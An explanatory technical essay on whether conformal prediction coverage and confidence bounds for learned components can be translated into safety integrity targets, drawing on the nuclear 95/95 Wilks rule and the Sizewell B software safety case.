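# Translating coverage and confidence levels into safety integrity targets

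## What coverage, confidence and safety integrity levels each promise

A safety integrity level is a grade that engineers assign to a function that lives depend on, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant or the braking of a train. It limits how often the function may fail dangerously and sets how carefully its makers must build and check it. General industry uses SIL 1 to SIL 4, from the standard IEC 61508. Carmakers use ASIL A to D, from ISO 26262, and aviation uses development assurance levels, DAL A to E.

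Some of these functions could contain components that learn from data, such as a neural network that recognises obstacles. Because nobody writes out the rules such a component follows, much of the evidence about it is statistical and comes from running it on examples with known answers and counting the errors. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turns such results into guarantees that hold for any model, however bad. The guarantee is a probability that the output contains the right answer (coverage), sometimes with a second probability that expresses how far one can trust the first (confidence). Neither is a failure rate per hour or a SIL, and whether coverage and confidence can be translated into either depends on exactly what each term means.

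### A prediction set from nine examples

Split conformal prediction starts from a trained model and a calibration set of labelled examples that the model did not see in training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure for an image classifier with about 500 calibration examples, but nine are enough to show how it works.

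Suppose a classifier gives each photograph of a road sign three probabilities, one each for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit". The score for a calibration photograph is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer, so a high score means that the classifier was badly wrong. Say that nine calibration photographs have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.34, 0.61 and 0.90.

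The user next chooses an error level α (alpha). Here it is 0.2, because the user wants the right answer to be in the output at least 80% of the time. The threshold is the score whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration examples. Here the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.61. For a new photograph, the method outputs every answer with a score of at most 0.61. If the classifier gives 0.55 to "stop", 0.41 to "yield" and 0.04 to "speed limit", the scores are 0.45, 0.59 and 0.96, and the output is "stop, yield". If it gives 0.97 to "stop", the output is "stop" alone. This output is called a prediction set, and it grows when the classifier spreads probability over more answers.

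This works because of where the score of the new photograph's true answer, which is still unknown, would rank among the nine old scores. If the new photograph is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when that score is among the lowest eight, so the chance is eight in ten, ignoring ties. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

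That argument holds even if the classifier is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that scores made of random noise would still give valid sets. The sets would be random selections of labels, large enough to reach the promised coverage but otherwise useless. The same method works for numerical outputs. In the version that opens *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the prediction set is the interval given by the model's prediction plus or minus the threshold.

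The recipe can also have too few examples to produce a finite threshold. With nine examples and α = 0.05, the threshold would be the tenth-ranked score, but there are only nine. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold to infinity in that case. The prediction set then contains every possible answer, so the guarantee holds but is uninformative.

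### What the 80% averages over

"Of the same kind" means exchangeable. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) formally defines the calibration examples and the new case as exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same under every reordering. Loosely speaking, you can't tell from the data which example came last. Independent draws from one fixed source are always exchangeable. Exchangeability fails if, for example, the calibration photographs were taken in summer and the new one in winter, and the guarantee then lapses without warning.

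Even where the assumption holds, the errors may be unevenly distributed. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which proposes a measure of how well a dataset covers operating conditions, points out that conformal sets can reach their nominal coverage while the errors concentrate in regions with few examples. This matters to safety engineers because a safety function often exists to handle rare situations.

The 80% is marginal coverage, which means it averages over new cases and also over all the calibration sets that one might have drawn. Lindemann and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot that has to find two locations using noisy sensors. They aimed for 95% coverage and repeated the experiment 500 times, each time with a new calibration set and one new test case. With 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration samples, the observed coverage was 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7%, which is as close to 95% as one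 could expect from 500 repetitions. But an operator normally calibrates once and then makes thousands of predictions with the same threshold.

The coverage of a particular calibration set, called its calibration-conditional coverage, therefore depends on which examples happen to be drawn. If the scores vary continuously, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For the nine road signs, the average is the promised 80%, but about one calibration set in five gives coverage below 70%, and about one in fourteen gives less than 60%. More data narrows the spread. With 500 examples and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is only about 1.3 percentage points.

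### Two nested probabilities

Someone certifying a single system would rather have a statement about the calibration set actually in use. The closest available is a PAC-style ("probably approximately correct") bound, under which the error rate is at most ε (epsilon) with confidence 1 − δ (delta). The error rate is measured over new cases with the calibration set held fixed, and δ limits the probability of having drawn a calibration set for which that rate exceeds ε.

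If a thousand teams each draw their own calibration set from the same source and compute a threshold with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, on average at least 950 of them will have a system that errs on no more than 10% of new cases. The other 50 or so may have a system that errs more often. Those teams cannot tell this from their calibration data, and the poor threshold affects every prediction they go on to make.

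The method barely changes. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) builds both kinds of set from the same procedure, and uses the older name "tolerance regions" for the two-probability kind. In the simplest version that Lindemann and colleagues give, one picks a stricter threshold: the score at level 1 − ε + √(ln(1/δ)/2n) instead of 1 − ε. With 500 calibration examples and the values above, this means taking the 479th-ranked score instead of the 451st. The sets become somewhat larger, and that is the price of the second probability. (This version is cautious, and tighter corrections exist.)

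The symbols and terms in the literature can mislead. Lindemann and colleagues write δ for the error level and β for the doubt, but they also use "confidence" for the marginal probability 1 − α. A claim of "95% confidence" can therefore mean either a marginal probability of 95% or a doubt of 5%. The error in all these statements is miscoverage, which means only that the true answer was missing from the set, not that anyone was hurt as a result.

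### The targets

*Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), describes the scheme of IEC 61508, a standard that dates from 1998 and whose current edition dates from 2010. A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a single safety function, such as "close this valve when the pressure is too high", not to a whole system. If the function has to act less than once a year on average, it works in low-demand mode, and its target is a probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that it fails dangerously when it is needed. If it has to act more often, or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

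The table compares these targets with those of other industries. The SIL values are Lundteigen's. The approximate hourly figures for ASILs come from *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020), which compares the levels of several industries to show AI developers the order of magnitude they face. The aviation rates come from *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, and the table matches them to DALs as Lohn does. The railway rows are definitions from a European Commission regulation (2015).

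| Scheme | Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| General industry (IEC 61508) | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| | SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| | SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Road vehicles (ISO 26262), as commonly quoted | ASIL D | – | 10⁻⁸ |
| | ASIL C | – | 10⁻⁷ |
| | ASIL B | – | 10⁻⁷ |
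| | ASIL A | – | 10⁻⁶ |
| Aviation, per flight hour | DAL A (catastrophic) | – | 10⁻⁹ or less |
| | DAL B (hazardous) | – | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| | DAL C (major) | – | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| | DAL D (minor) | – | 10⁻³ or less |
| | DAL E (no safety effect) | – | no requirement |
| European railways, per operating hour | "highly improbable" | – | 10⁻⁹ or less |
| | "improbable" | – | 10⁻⁷ or less |

The rows are less comparable than they look. The aviation figure is an average, calculated by dividing the expected number of times a given failure condition will occur over the life of the whole fleet by the fleet's total flight hours. Meeting that figure is only part of the FAA's requirement. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability, and a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a condition is extremely improbable.

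Railway engineers would call the figures in the last two rows tolerable hazard rates (THR), the highest acceptable rates of dangerous failure. The European Commission offers them as design targets to applicants who choose to demonstrate safety by estimating risk explicitly. Lundteigen reports that some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic to build and operate, while many railway signalling functions comply with it because little else is available to reduce the risk.

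The two SIL columns differ by a constant factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year (8,760). That factor is not a valid conversion rule for a component that makes ten decisions a second. The driverless train case includes the arithmetic for such a component.

### How a function gets its level

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and rates how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the failure matters. Controllability runs from C1, where drivers can easily keep control, to C3, where they mostly cannot. Engineers then use a table to find the safety integrity level for each combination of ratings.

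In the table Lohn reproduces, the sum of the three digits determines the ASIL. A sum of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B, seven gives A, and anything lower gives no ASIL. Of the 36 combinations, one gives ASIL D and half give no ASIL. Inadvertent airbag deployment is an example of a D, and losing the rear lights on both sides is an example of an A. The level also depends on things outside the component. A manufacturer who restricts an automated car to dry, sunny regions may lower the exposure rating and with it the ASIL. Removing the attentive driver pushes controllability towards C3, and the ASIL up.

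In aviation, the tolerable failure rate and the DAL depend only on the severity of the failure's worst credible effect, which ranges from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". In general industry, analysts compare the risk without the safety function to the risk they are willing to accept, and the function must reduce the risk to that level. A function that may fail at most once in 200 demands cuts the frequency of the hazardous event by a factor of 200, which puts it within SIL 2.

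### Duties, and two kinds of failure

For developers, a safety level is mostly a list of things to do. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes the usual sequence: developers assess the risk, write safety requirements that reduce it, attach levels to requirements or components, and then develop and check the software with the rigour each level prescribes. Under IEC 61508, for example, automated checking of program code for error-prone constructions carries no recommendation at SIL 1 or 2, but a developer who omits it at SIL 3 or 4 has to explain why. DASA, the Australian defence aviation regulator, likewise says that a higher DAL means more certification objectives to satisfy, and therefore more confidence in the software.

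Graydon finds three ways in which a level relates to confidence. It can express the confidence people need in the safety of the system, the confidence they need in a component, or roughly how much confidence the evidence deserves. All three are judgements about an argument, whereas 1 − δ is a probability over possible calibration sets.

A standard with numerical targets still depends heavily on procedure because the numbers cover only some kinds of failure. Hardware suffers random failures, such as valves sticking and chips burning out. Engineers can measure the rates of these failures on thousands of identical parts and use them to calculate the probability that the system fails. Mistakes in a design or program cause systematic failures, which recur in every copy of the product whenever the triggering conditions recur. *Introduction to DO-178C*, published by Rapita Systems, a vendor of software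 verification tools, states that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such errors. In aviation, developers follow prescribed activities to find and remove them during development. The FAA gives a practical reason for this approach. Engineers used to catch design errors by exhaustive testing, but in a complex, integrated system nobody can run all the tests or even list all the states.

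ISO 26262's numerical rates concern random hardware failures, so the 10⁻⁸ beside ASIL D in the table is not a permitted rate for a neural network's mistakes. If a network misreads a certain sign in low sun, that is a systematic failure, even though no programmer made a mistake, because the error will recur whenever those conditions return, on every car that uses the same network.

Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting artificial intelligence in safety functions at all, and gives her own reasons why its requirements are hard to meet. For example, the training data amount to an implicit specification, and nobody can review a trained network the way they would review code. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sets out some ways forward and is being developed into a formal standard.

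### Does software have a failure rate?

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, states that the likelihood of an error in software "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". Lohn quotes that sentence next to one from the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which calls the probability that a single software function fails "difficult at best" to determine and rules out historical data as a basis for it. The case for this view is reasonably strong, because a program does not wear out, a bug is either present or not, and the same input and internal state always produce the same behavior, right or wrong.

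The opposing view, which Graydon reports from work by Bloomfield, Littlewood and others, is that even a program that never changes can have a failure rate, because its inputs vary. Inputs arrive with some frequency in expected use, and the fraction of them that triggers a failure is the rate. Because this rate is unknown, Bloomfield and his co-workers propose describing it with a probability distribution, which narrows as testing and analysis accumulate. They suggest a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail towards high failure rates, so its average can lie far above its most likely value. With a spread parameter σ of 1.5, the average is about 29 times higher.

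The distribution would sometimes come from tests but often from experts, and this part of the proposal is weaker. In one exercise, twelve experts judged the same specimen system. Three doubted it so much that they gave it a very high failure rate, and the average rates from the other nine still spread over two or three orders of magnitude. A disagreement that large could move a system by two or three SILs.

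An engineer could accept both views, because the sentence in DO-178C is about whether software contains an error, while Bloomfield's rate is about how often operation encounters one. Conformal prediction belongs with the second view because the trained model is fixed, its mistakes are systematic, and the only randomness is in which cases occur. Someone who rejects failure rates for software on principle therefore has no reason to accept a coverage guarantee as evidence for a SIL, however small α is. Even if failure rates are accepted, the guarantee still depends on exchangeability, so an engineer has to ask whether the calibration cases arose in the same way as the cases in operation will.

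### What stands between a bound and a target

Even if the rate makes sense, a PAC-style bound consists of two probabilities, while a target is normally one number. An error rate of at most 10⁻³ with 95% confidence is not a pfd of 10⁻³, because the remaining 5% of doubt covers rates that could be far worse. Functional safety does sometimes use a second number. Lundteigen describes a route through IEC 61508, called 2H, that requires analysts to include the uncertainty in their failure rates in the calculation, for example by using a pfd that they can be 90% sure of. But that route is for hardware with a record in the field, and it sets a confidence level without specifying how the remaining 10% of doubt affects the risk.

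Coverage is measured in errors per prediction, while most entries in the table are measured in dangerous failures per hour. Converting one to the other requires information that conformal prediction does not provide: how many predictions the component makes in an hour, which of its errors are dangerous, and whether a mistake on one camera image makes the same mistake on the next more likely.

The last obstacle is the amount of data. The calibration set in Angelopoulos and Bates's example has about 500 items. To establish a failure rate under route 2H, the certification company Exida suggests 30 million hours of operation, spread over at least ten different applications. Lundteigen calculates that a thousand devices would need 3.4 years to collect that much, and adds that a software or hardware upgrade can invalidate the operating experience. Retraining a learned component is such an upgrade,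 so each round could invalidate the experience collected before it.

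## Reactor accident simulations: the 95/95 rule and its 59 runs

Nuclear engineers have long used small samples to get PAC-style bounds for loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a pipe breaks, water escapes from the reactor and the fuel starts to overheat. The fuel sits in thin metal tubes called cladding, and US rules require the calculated peak temperature of the cladding to stay at or below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Engineers simulate the accident on a computer because they can't test it on a working power station.

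### How "high probability" became 95/95

From 1974, anyone applying for a reactor licence had to run the accident simulation with prescribed, pessimistic assumptions. The result was a single temperature with no probability attached. Research later showed that these temperatures were far too high and that they restricted the operation of some plants without making them safer. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, began to allow realistic simulations, provided that applicants quantified the uncertainty and showed "with a high probability" that the limits would not be exceeded.

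The NRC staff quantified that phrase in *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), a guide for applicants. They would accept 95%, mainly because they already accepted it in similar calculations, such as those of the margin before a film of steam forms on the fuel and insulates it. They did not derive the figure from a tolerable accident rate.

The guide did not require a second probability. An applicant who could justify a normal distribution could use the average plus two standard deviations. This is roughly the 97.7th percentile, and the margin above the 95th allowed for uncertainty about the exact distribution. The staff added that more detailed techniques might need confidence levels.

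Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, proposed such a technique in 2003 under the name ASTRUM. Each run of the simulation draws random values for the uncertain inputs and computes the accident from start to finish. For example, the pipe is equally likely to break clean through or split, and the rate at which water escapes varies according to a distribution based on experiments. Westinghouse chose to state its results at 95% coverage with 95% confidence ("95/95"), and NRC staff accepted this in their *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* (2004).

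The statistics behind ASTRUM go back to Samuel Wilks, an American statistician who worked out in 1941 how many observations are needed to set such limits. His method became popular in the nuclear industry because it is simple and fits into existing regulatory frameworks, according to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*. Hallee (2019), in *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU*, describes a proposal to use the same kind of method for a US test reactor.

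### Where the 59 comes from

Let T be the temperature that exactly 5% of all possible runs would exceed. A single run stays below T with probability 0.95, so n independent runs all stay below it with probability 0.95ⁿ. Now suppose that an engineer makes n runs and takes the highest temperature among them as the limit. The limit is too low only if every one of the runs stayed below T. The doubt is therefore

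δ = (1 − ε)ⁿ,

with ε = 0.05 here. For 58 runs this is 0.0510, which is slightly too much, and for 59 runs it is 0.0485. The engineer can then be 95% confident that at most 5% of further runs would exceed the highest of the 59.

Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, derive the formula by treating the simulation as a black box that turns random inputs into random outputs. The formula doesn't depend on the physics, the shape of the output distribution or the number of uncertain inputs, so 59 runs are enough whether there are five uncertain inputs or fifty.

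This method is split conformal prediction with the largest calibration score as the threshold. The runs are the calibration set, the score is the simulated temperature, and the prediction set is every temperature up to the threshold. With this threshold, the Beta distribution described earlier has parameters n and 1, so coverage falls below 1 − ε with probability exactly (1 − ε)ⁿ. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* traces the connection in detail and describes conformal prediction as a "conditional" version of the older tolerance limits. The reactor engineer uses one limit for all runs, whereas a conformal set usually changes with the model's prediction for each new case.

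Wilks's exact formula also needs far less data than the simple correction from Lindemann and colleagues, which needs about 600 samples to give a finite threshold at 95/95. The number of samples the correction needs grows with 1/ε², so for ε = 0.001 it needs about 1.5 million, while Wilks's formula needs 2,995.

### Confidence is cheap, coverage is dear

Solving the formula for n gives n = ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε). When ε is small, −ln(1 − ε) is almost equal to ε, so

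n ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε.

The required number of failure-free runs grows only logarithmically as the allowed doubt (one minus the confidence) shrinks, but roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error rate. At ε = 0.05, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.999% increases the number of runs from 59 to 225, a factor of about 3.8. Keeping the confidence at 95% and cutting ε a thousandfold, to 0.00005, increases it to 59,914. At ε = 0.05, each failure-free run multiplies the remaining doubt by 0.95, so doubt shrinks exponentially. When failures are a thousand times rarer, each failure-free run is about a thousand times less informative.

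The table applies the formula to error levels from one in ten to one in a billion. The second column gives 1/α − 1, the size of the smallest calibration set for which ordinary conformal prediction has a finite threshold. The other columns give the number of samples needed for a PAC-style bound when the largest score is the threshold, which is also the length of the equivalent failure-free test.

| Error level (α or ε) | Minimum for a marginal guarantee | n at 70% confidence | n at 95% confidence | n at 99% confidence |
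|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 12 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 24 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 120 | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 999 | 1,204 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 12,040 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99,999 | 120,000 | 300,000 | 461,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 1.2 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 12 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 120 million | 300 million | 461 million |
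| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 1.2 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

(Entries from 100,000 upwards are rounded, apart from 99,999.)

For small error levels, the last three columns are about 1.2, 3.0 and 4.6 divided by ε. The second column requires fewer samples but gives a weaker guarantee. With 19 samples and α = 0.05, the marginal coverage is 95%, but the coverage for the calibration set actually drawn falls below 95% with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%.

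If an error is a dangerous failure and each sample is a realistic demand, the table can be compared with the low-demand SILs. For example, showing at 95% confidence that a function is within SIL 4 (a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴) takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. Reactor simulation studies used far fewer runs when the 95/95 rule became established. Pál and Makai considered even about 700 runs very demanding computationally.

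### What an exceedance costs

The highest of 59 runs can be an awkward limit, because one freak result may push it above 2,200°F. An engineer can ignore the highest result and use the second highest, but has to pay for this with more runs. If k results are allowed to lie above the limit, the doubt becomes the probability of seeing k or fewer exceedances when the true rate is ε:

δ = Σ C(n, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k.

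Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. For one exceedance in 93 runs, the two terms are 0.0085 and 0.0415, which add to just under 0.05.

| Results allowed above the limit | Runs needed for 95/95 | Average coverage of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 98.3% |
| 1 | 93 | 97.9% |
| 2 | 124 | 97.6% |
| 3 | 153 | 97.4% |

Allowing one exceedance therefore adds 34 runs to the requirement, and allowing a second and a third adds another 31 and 29. The requirement grows in nearly the same proportion at stricter levels. For ε = 10⁻³, allowing one exceedance raises it from about 3,000 runs to about 4,700. As the last column shows, the extra runs give a limit that overshoots the 95% target by less.

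The engineer has to choose a row before seeing any results. Suppose a team plans 59 runs, sees one exceedance, and adds 34 more to reach the 93 in the second row. This procedure gives the team two chances to pass. If the true exceedance rate is 5%, the team's overall probability of passing is 7.5%, so its confidence is 92.5%, not 95%.

### The quarrel over 124 runs

The number 124 has a second origin, which led to a heated exchange at a hearing on 14 November 2002. Framatome, another reactor manufacturer, had made 59 runs and wanted them to cover the peak temperature and two limits on how much of the cladding oxidises. In the transcript, the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal-Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2002), Yuri Orechwa of the NRC staff accepted 59 runs for the temperature alone but wanted 124 for all three criteria.

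His number follows from the same mathematics. If each criterion gets its own limit, the highest temperature and the highest value of each of the two oxidation measures may come from three different runs, and a new run can exceed any of the three limits. The guaranteed coverage is then the same as for a single limit set at the third-highest result, which takes 124 runs to meet the 95/95 rule.

Graham Wallis, who chaired the hearing, objected that the outputs are related. If temperature and oxidation always rose and fell together, the hottest run would also be the most oxidised, and 59 runs would be enough. Framatome's oxidation result was also around 0.8%, far below the 17% limit. Orechwa replied that the number 59 comes from assuming only that the distribution is continuous, and that using a correlation found in the results requires a different analysis, one that produces a probability. By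 the end the two men more or less agreed that Framatome's argument was flawed, though its data were probably fine.

The sign test, which Pál and Makai recommended that same year, avoids this problem by counting a run as a success only if it meets all three criteria. If 59 out of 59 runs succeed, one can be 95% confident that at least 95% of runs would meet all three, however the outputs are related. The test only checks limits fixed in advance, whereas Westinghouse's 124 runs, which the NRC accepted two years later, also give a numerical bound for each output. For a learned component that can go wrong in several ways, that check may be enough, and defining a single "dangerous error" in advance requires much less testing than bounding every kind of error separately.

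### Objections to the 59-run practice

Some critics consider the bound wasteful. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645. The 59-run limit was 2.313, about 41% too high and close to the 99th percentile. This errs on the side of safety, but a plant operator may have to give up operating margin.

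The limit also varies widely from one set of runs to another. Hessling (2016), in *Sampling Variance and Bias of the Wilks Conservative Estimate of Confidence Intervals*, argues that the method only appears to be an ideal tool. The Beta distribution implies that the highest of 59 runs falls between the 95th and the 99.9th percentile in nine repetitions out of ten. For the standard normal distribution, that range is 1.65 to 3.13. A second set of 59 runs has an even chance of producing a higher maximum than the first, so a maximum just below 2,200°F could be followed by one above it. This variation doesn't make the 95/95 statement false, because the statement allows for it.

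A more recent objection is that the bound does not reflect how likely the simulated scenario is. Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026), in *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, simulated a smaller pipe break with different combinations of emergency pumps available. They used a stricter limit of 600°C because their model of the core was too coarse to capture local hot spots. With only the low-pressure pumps working, 5 of 59 runs exceeded 600°C, so the plant failed the 95/95 test. But the probability of that combination was 0.12% in the plant's risk model. Using 72 runs weighted by probability, they estimated that the temperature would stay below the limit in 83% of cases with only those pumps, and in 99.98% of cases across all the combinations.

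The two percentages differ almost entirely because of the 0.12%, which comes from the risk model, not the simulations. The 99.98% also has no confidence level, because the 72 runs used hand-picked input values rather than a random sample. The example is still a fair criticism of looking at one scenario in isolation.

None of these objections concerns the gap between the simulation and a real reactor, which seems to me the wrong place for silence.

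Engineers program the runs as independent draws from one distribution, so the runs are exchangeable with one another, but a real accident may not behave like another draw. The experiments used to check the simulations mostly come from facilities much smaller than a power reactor, and the NRC guide requires applicants to justify applying the results at full scale. At the 2002 hearing, Orechwa complained that Framatome had dealt with this in about five pages. More runs would describe the simulation more precisely, but they would not show whether it matches a real accident.

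### Why 5% is acceptable here

Read as a pfd, an error rate of 5% would qualify only for SIL 1, the lowest level, and it is a strange figure to find in the licensing of a nuclear reactor. It is tolerable because it applies only once the accident has already begun. In a 2026 evaluation, the NRC describes a break in the main coolant pipes as "extremely unlikely". Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a break happens once in 100,000 years of reactor operation. If 5% of these accidents exceeded the temperature limit, that would be one in two million years, or about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. (This leaves out the 5% of doubt, which the Sizewell B case takes up.)

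The 5% describes uncertainty about the temperature when the equipment works as the analysis assumes, with one failure already included. It is not the failure rate of the emergency cooling system. In approving ASTRUM, the NRC staff reasoned that a probability above 95% was unnecessary for this kind of accident, because at that level uncertainty in the calculation no longer dominates the reliability of the cooling system.

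The argument is weaker for small breaks, which are more common but have to meet the same 95% criterion. For these, the NRC staff argued that risk depends much more on whether the equipment is available and whether operators recognise what is happening. This shows only that the risk left by the 95% criterion is smaller than others, and it could still be significant.

The 95/95 rule is adequate for a learned component only if something similarly rare has to happen before the component's errors matter. An obstacle detector that examines every camera image has no such protection, so nearly all of the reduction in risk has to come from lowering ε, and making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as much data.

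## The Sizewell B protection system: turning confidence into a probability of failure

The 95/95 rule leaves 5% doubt and provides no way to account for it. British engineers faced the same problem in the early 1990s, when they had to license the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear power station in an emergency.

People worried about the software before anyone had tested it. In June 1989 Malcolm Bruce, a member of Parliament, asked the government whether it was wise to rely solely on computers for the safety of the new reactors. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the minister replied that computers would run only the primary protection system, which was meant to cover every fault, and that Sizewell B would also have a secondary system without computers. By 1991, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would not let the software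 operate until the station's owner had made an acceptable safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose.

### From one in 10,000 to one in 1,000

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes that safety case. The original target for the primary system was a pfd of no more than 10⁻⁴. Nuclear experts examined how the makers had produced the software, its test results, and the findings of static analysis (checking program code without running it). They could not agree that this evidence supported 10⁻⁴ with enough confidence.

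The reviewers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that it would still meet its requirements if the primary system achieved only 10⁻³, partly because the secondary system, which is simpler and has fewer functions, could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the software at the new figure, based on how it was produced and on the static analysis. Extensive testing with statistically representative demands, done only after the reactor was licensed, supported 10⁻³ at a high confidence level.

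At one stage the reasoning seems to have been roughly that, if we are fairly confident the pfd is better than 10⁻⁴, we can claim only 10⁻³ and treat that figure as the true one. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody had clear answers about how confident the assessor was in 10⁻³, how confident the regulator needed to be, or, if the answer was 99%, what happened to the other 1% when the figure went into the plant's risk calculation.

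### The remaining 1%

Their own example is a system that handles 4,602 test demands without a failure, which supports a pfd below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. (The sample-size formula from the reactor simulations gives 4,603. The missing test turns out to matter, and the reason comes below.)

A risk calculation requires the probability that the system will fail on the next demand. If engineers knew the pfd exactly, that probability would be the pfd. Since they don't, they have to average over its possible values, weighting each by how likely they think it is. The result is the predictive failure probability, the single number that can be multiplied by the frequency of demands to give a frequency of accidents.

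Few experts can say how much weight every possible pfd deserves. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, therefore asked what follows if an expert will commit to only one statement: "I believe with probability 1 − δ that the pfd is at most ε." Many distributions of belief fit that statement, and the worst of them is easy to find. If the claim is true, the pfd is as high as the claim permits, which is ε. If the claim is false, the pfd is 1 and the system fails every time. The predictive failure probability is then at most

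(1 − δ) × ε + δ × 1 = ε + δ − εδ.

For 99% belief in a pfd of 10⁻³, this comes to 0.001 + 0.01 − 0.00001, or about 0.011, almost all of it from the 1% doubt. That is eleven times the claimed pfd, and it moves the system from the edge of SIL 3 down into SIL 1.

The formula treats ε and δ in exactly the same way, which is bad news for anyone with a strict target. To reach a predictive failure probability of 10⁻³, both numbers have to be below 10⁻³. Bloomfield and colleagues apply this to the Sizewell style of argument, in which an expert argues for a pfd ten times better than required and then claims only the requirement. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the doubt can be at most

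δ = (0.001 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0009,

so the expert needs 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴ to be entitled to 10⁻³. At the extremes, the expert could be certain of 10⁻³, or 99.9% sure that the system is perfect and never fails. For a target of 10⁻⁵ the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence or that anyone would believe them if they did.

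The assumption that a wrong claim means certain failure is pessimistic. If the expert could be sure that the true pfd was at most 100 times the claimed value, the worst pfd would be 0.1 instead of 1, and 99% confidence in 10⁻³ would give a predictive failure probability of about 0.002. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this option but consider it harder to defend, because it needs evidence about how high the pfd could be if the claim is wrong.

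### Splitting a target of one in 10,000

If the confidence from a failure-free test can serve as the expert's belief, an engineer who wants a predictive failure probability of 10⁻⁴ can split that probability between ε and δ in any proportion, but the number of tests needed depends on the split.

| Claimed pfd (ε) | Doubt (δ) | Confidence needed | Failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.991% | 932,000 |
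| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.995% | 198,000 |
| 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.999% | 127,900 |
| 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.9992% | 127,600 |
| 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.9999% | 139,500 |

The most efficient split needs about 127,600 failure-free demands, a little over four times the 29,956 that give plain 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴. It assigns 92% of the allowed probability of failure to ε, because here too greater confidence takes relatively few extra demands. The exact split hardly matters as long as ε gets about nine-tenths. The custom of claiming a pfd ten times better than required is inefficient when the evidence comes from tests, since it takes more than seven times as many demands as the most efficient split.

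### Confidence is not belief

The supposition at the start of that calculation is false as it stands. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "95% confidence". In the frequentist meaning, a system whose pfd is worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. In the Bayesian meaning, someone who has seen the test results believes with 95% probability that the pfd is within the bound.

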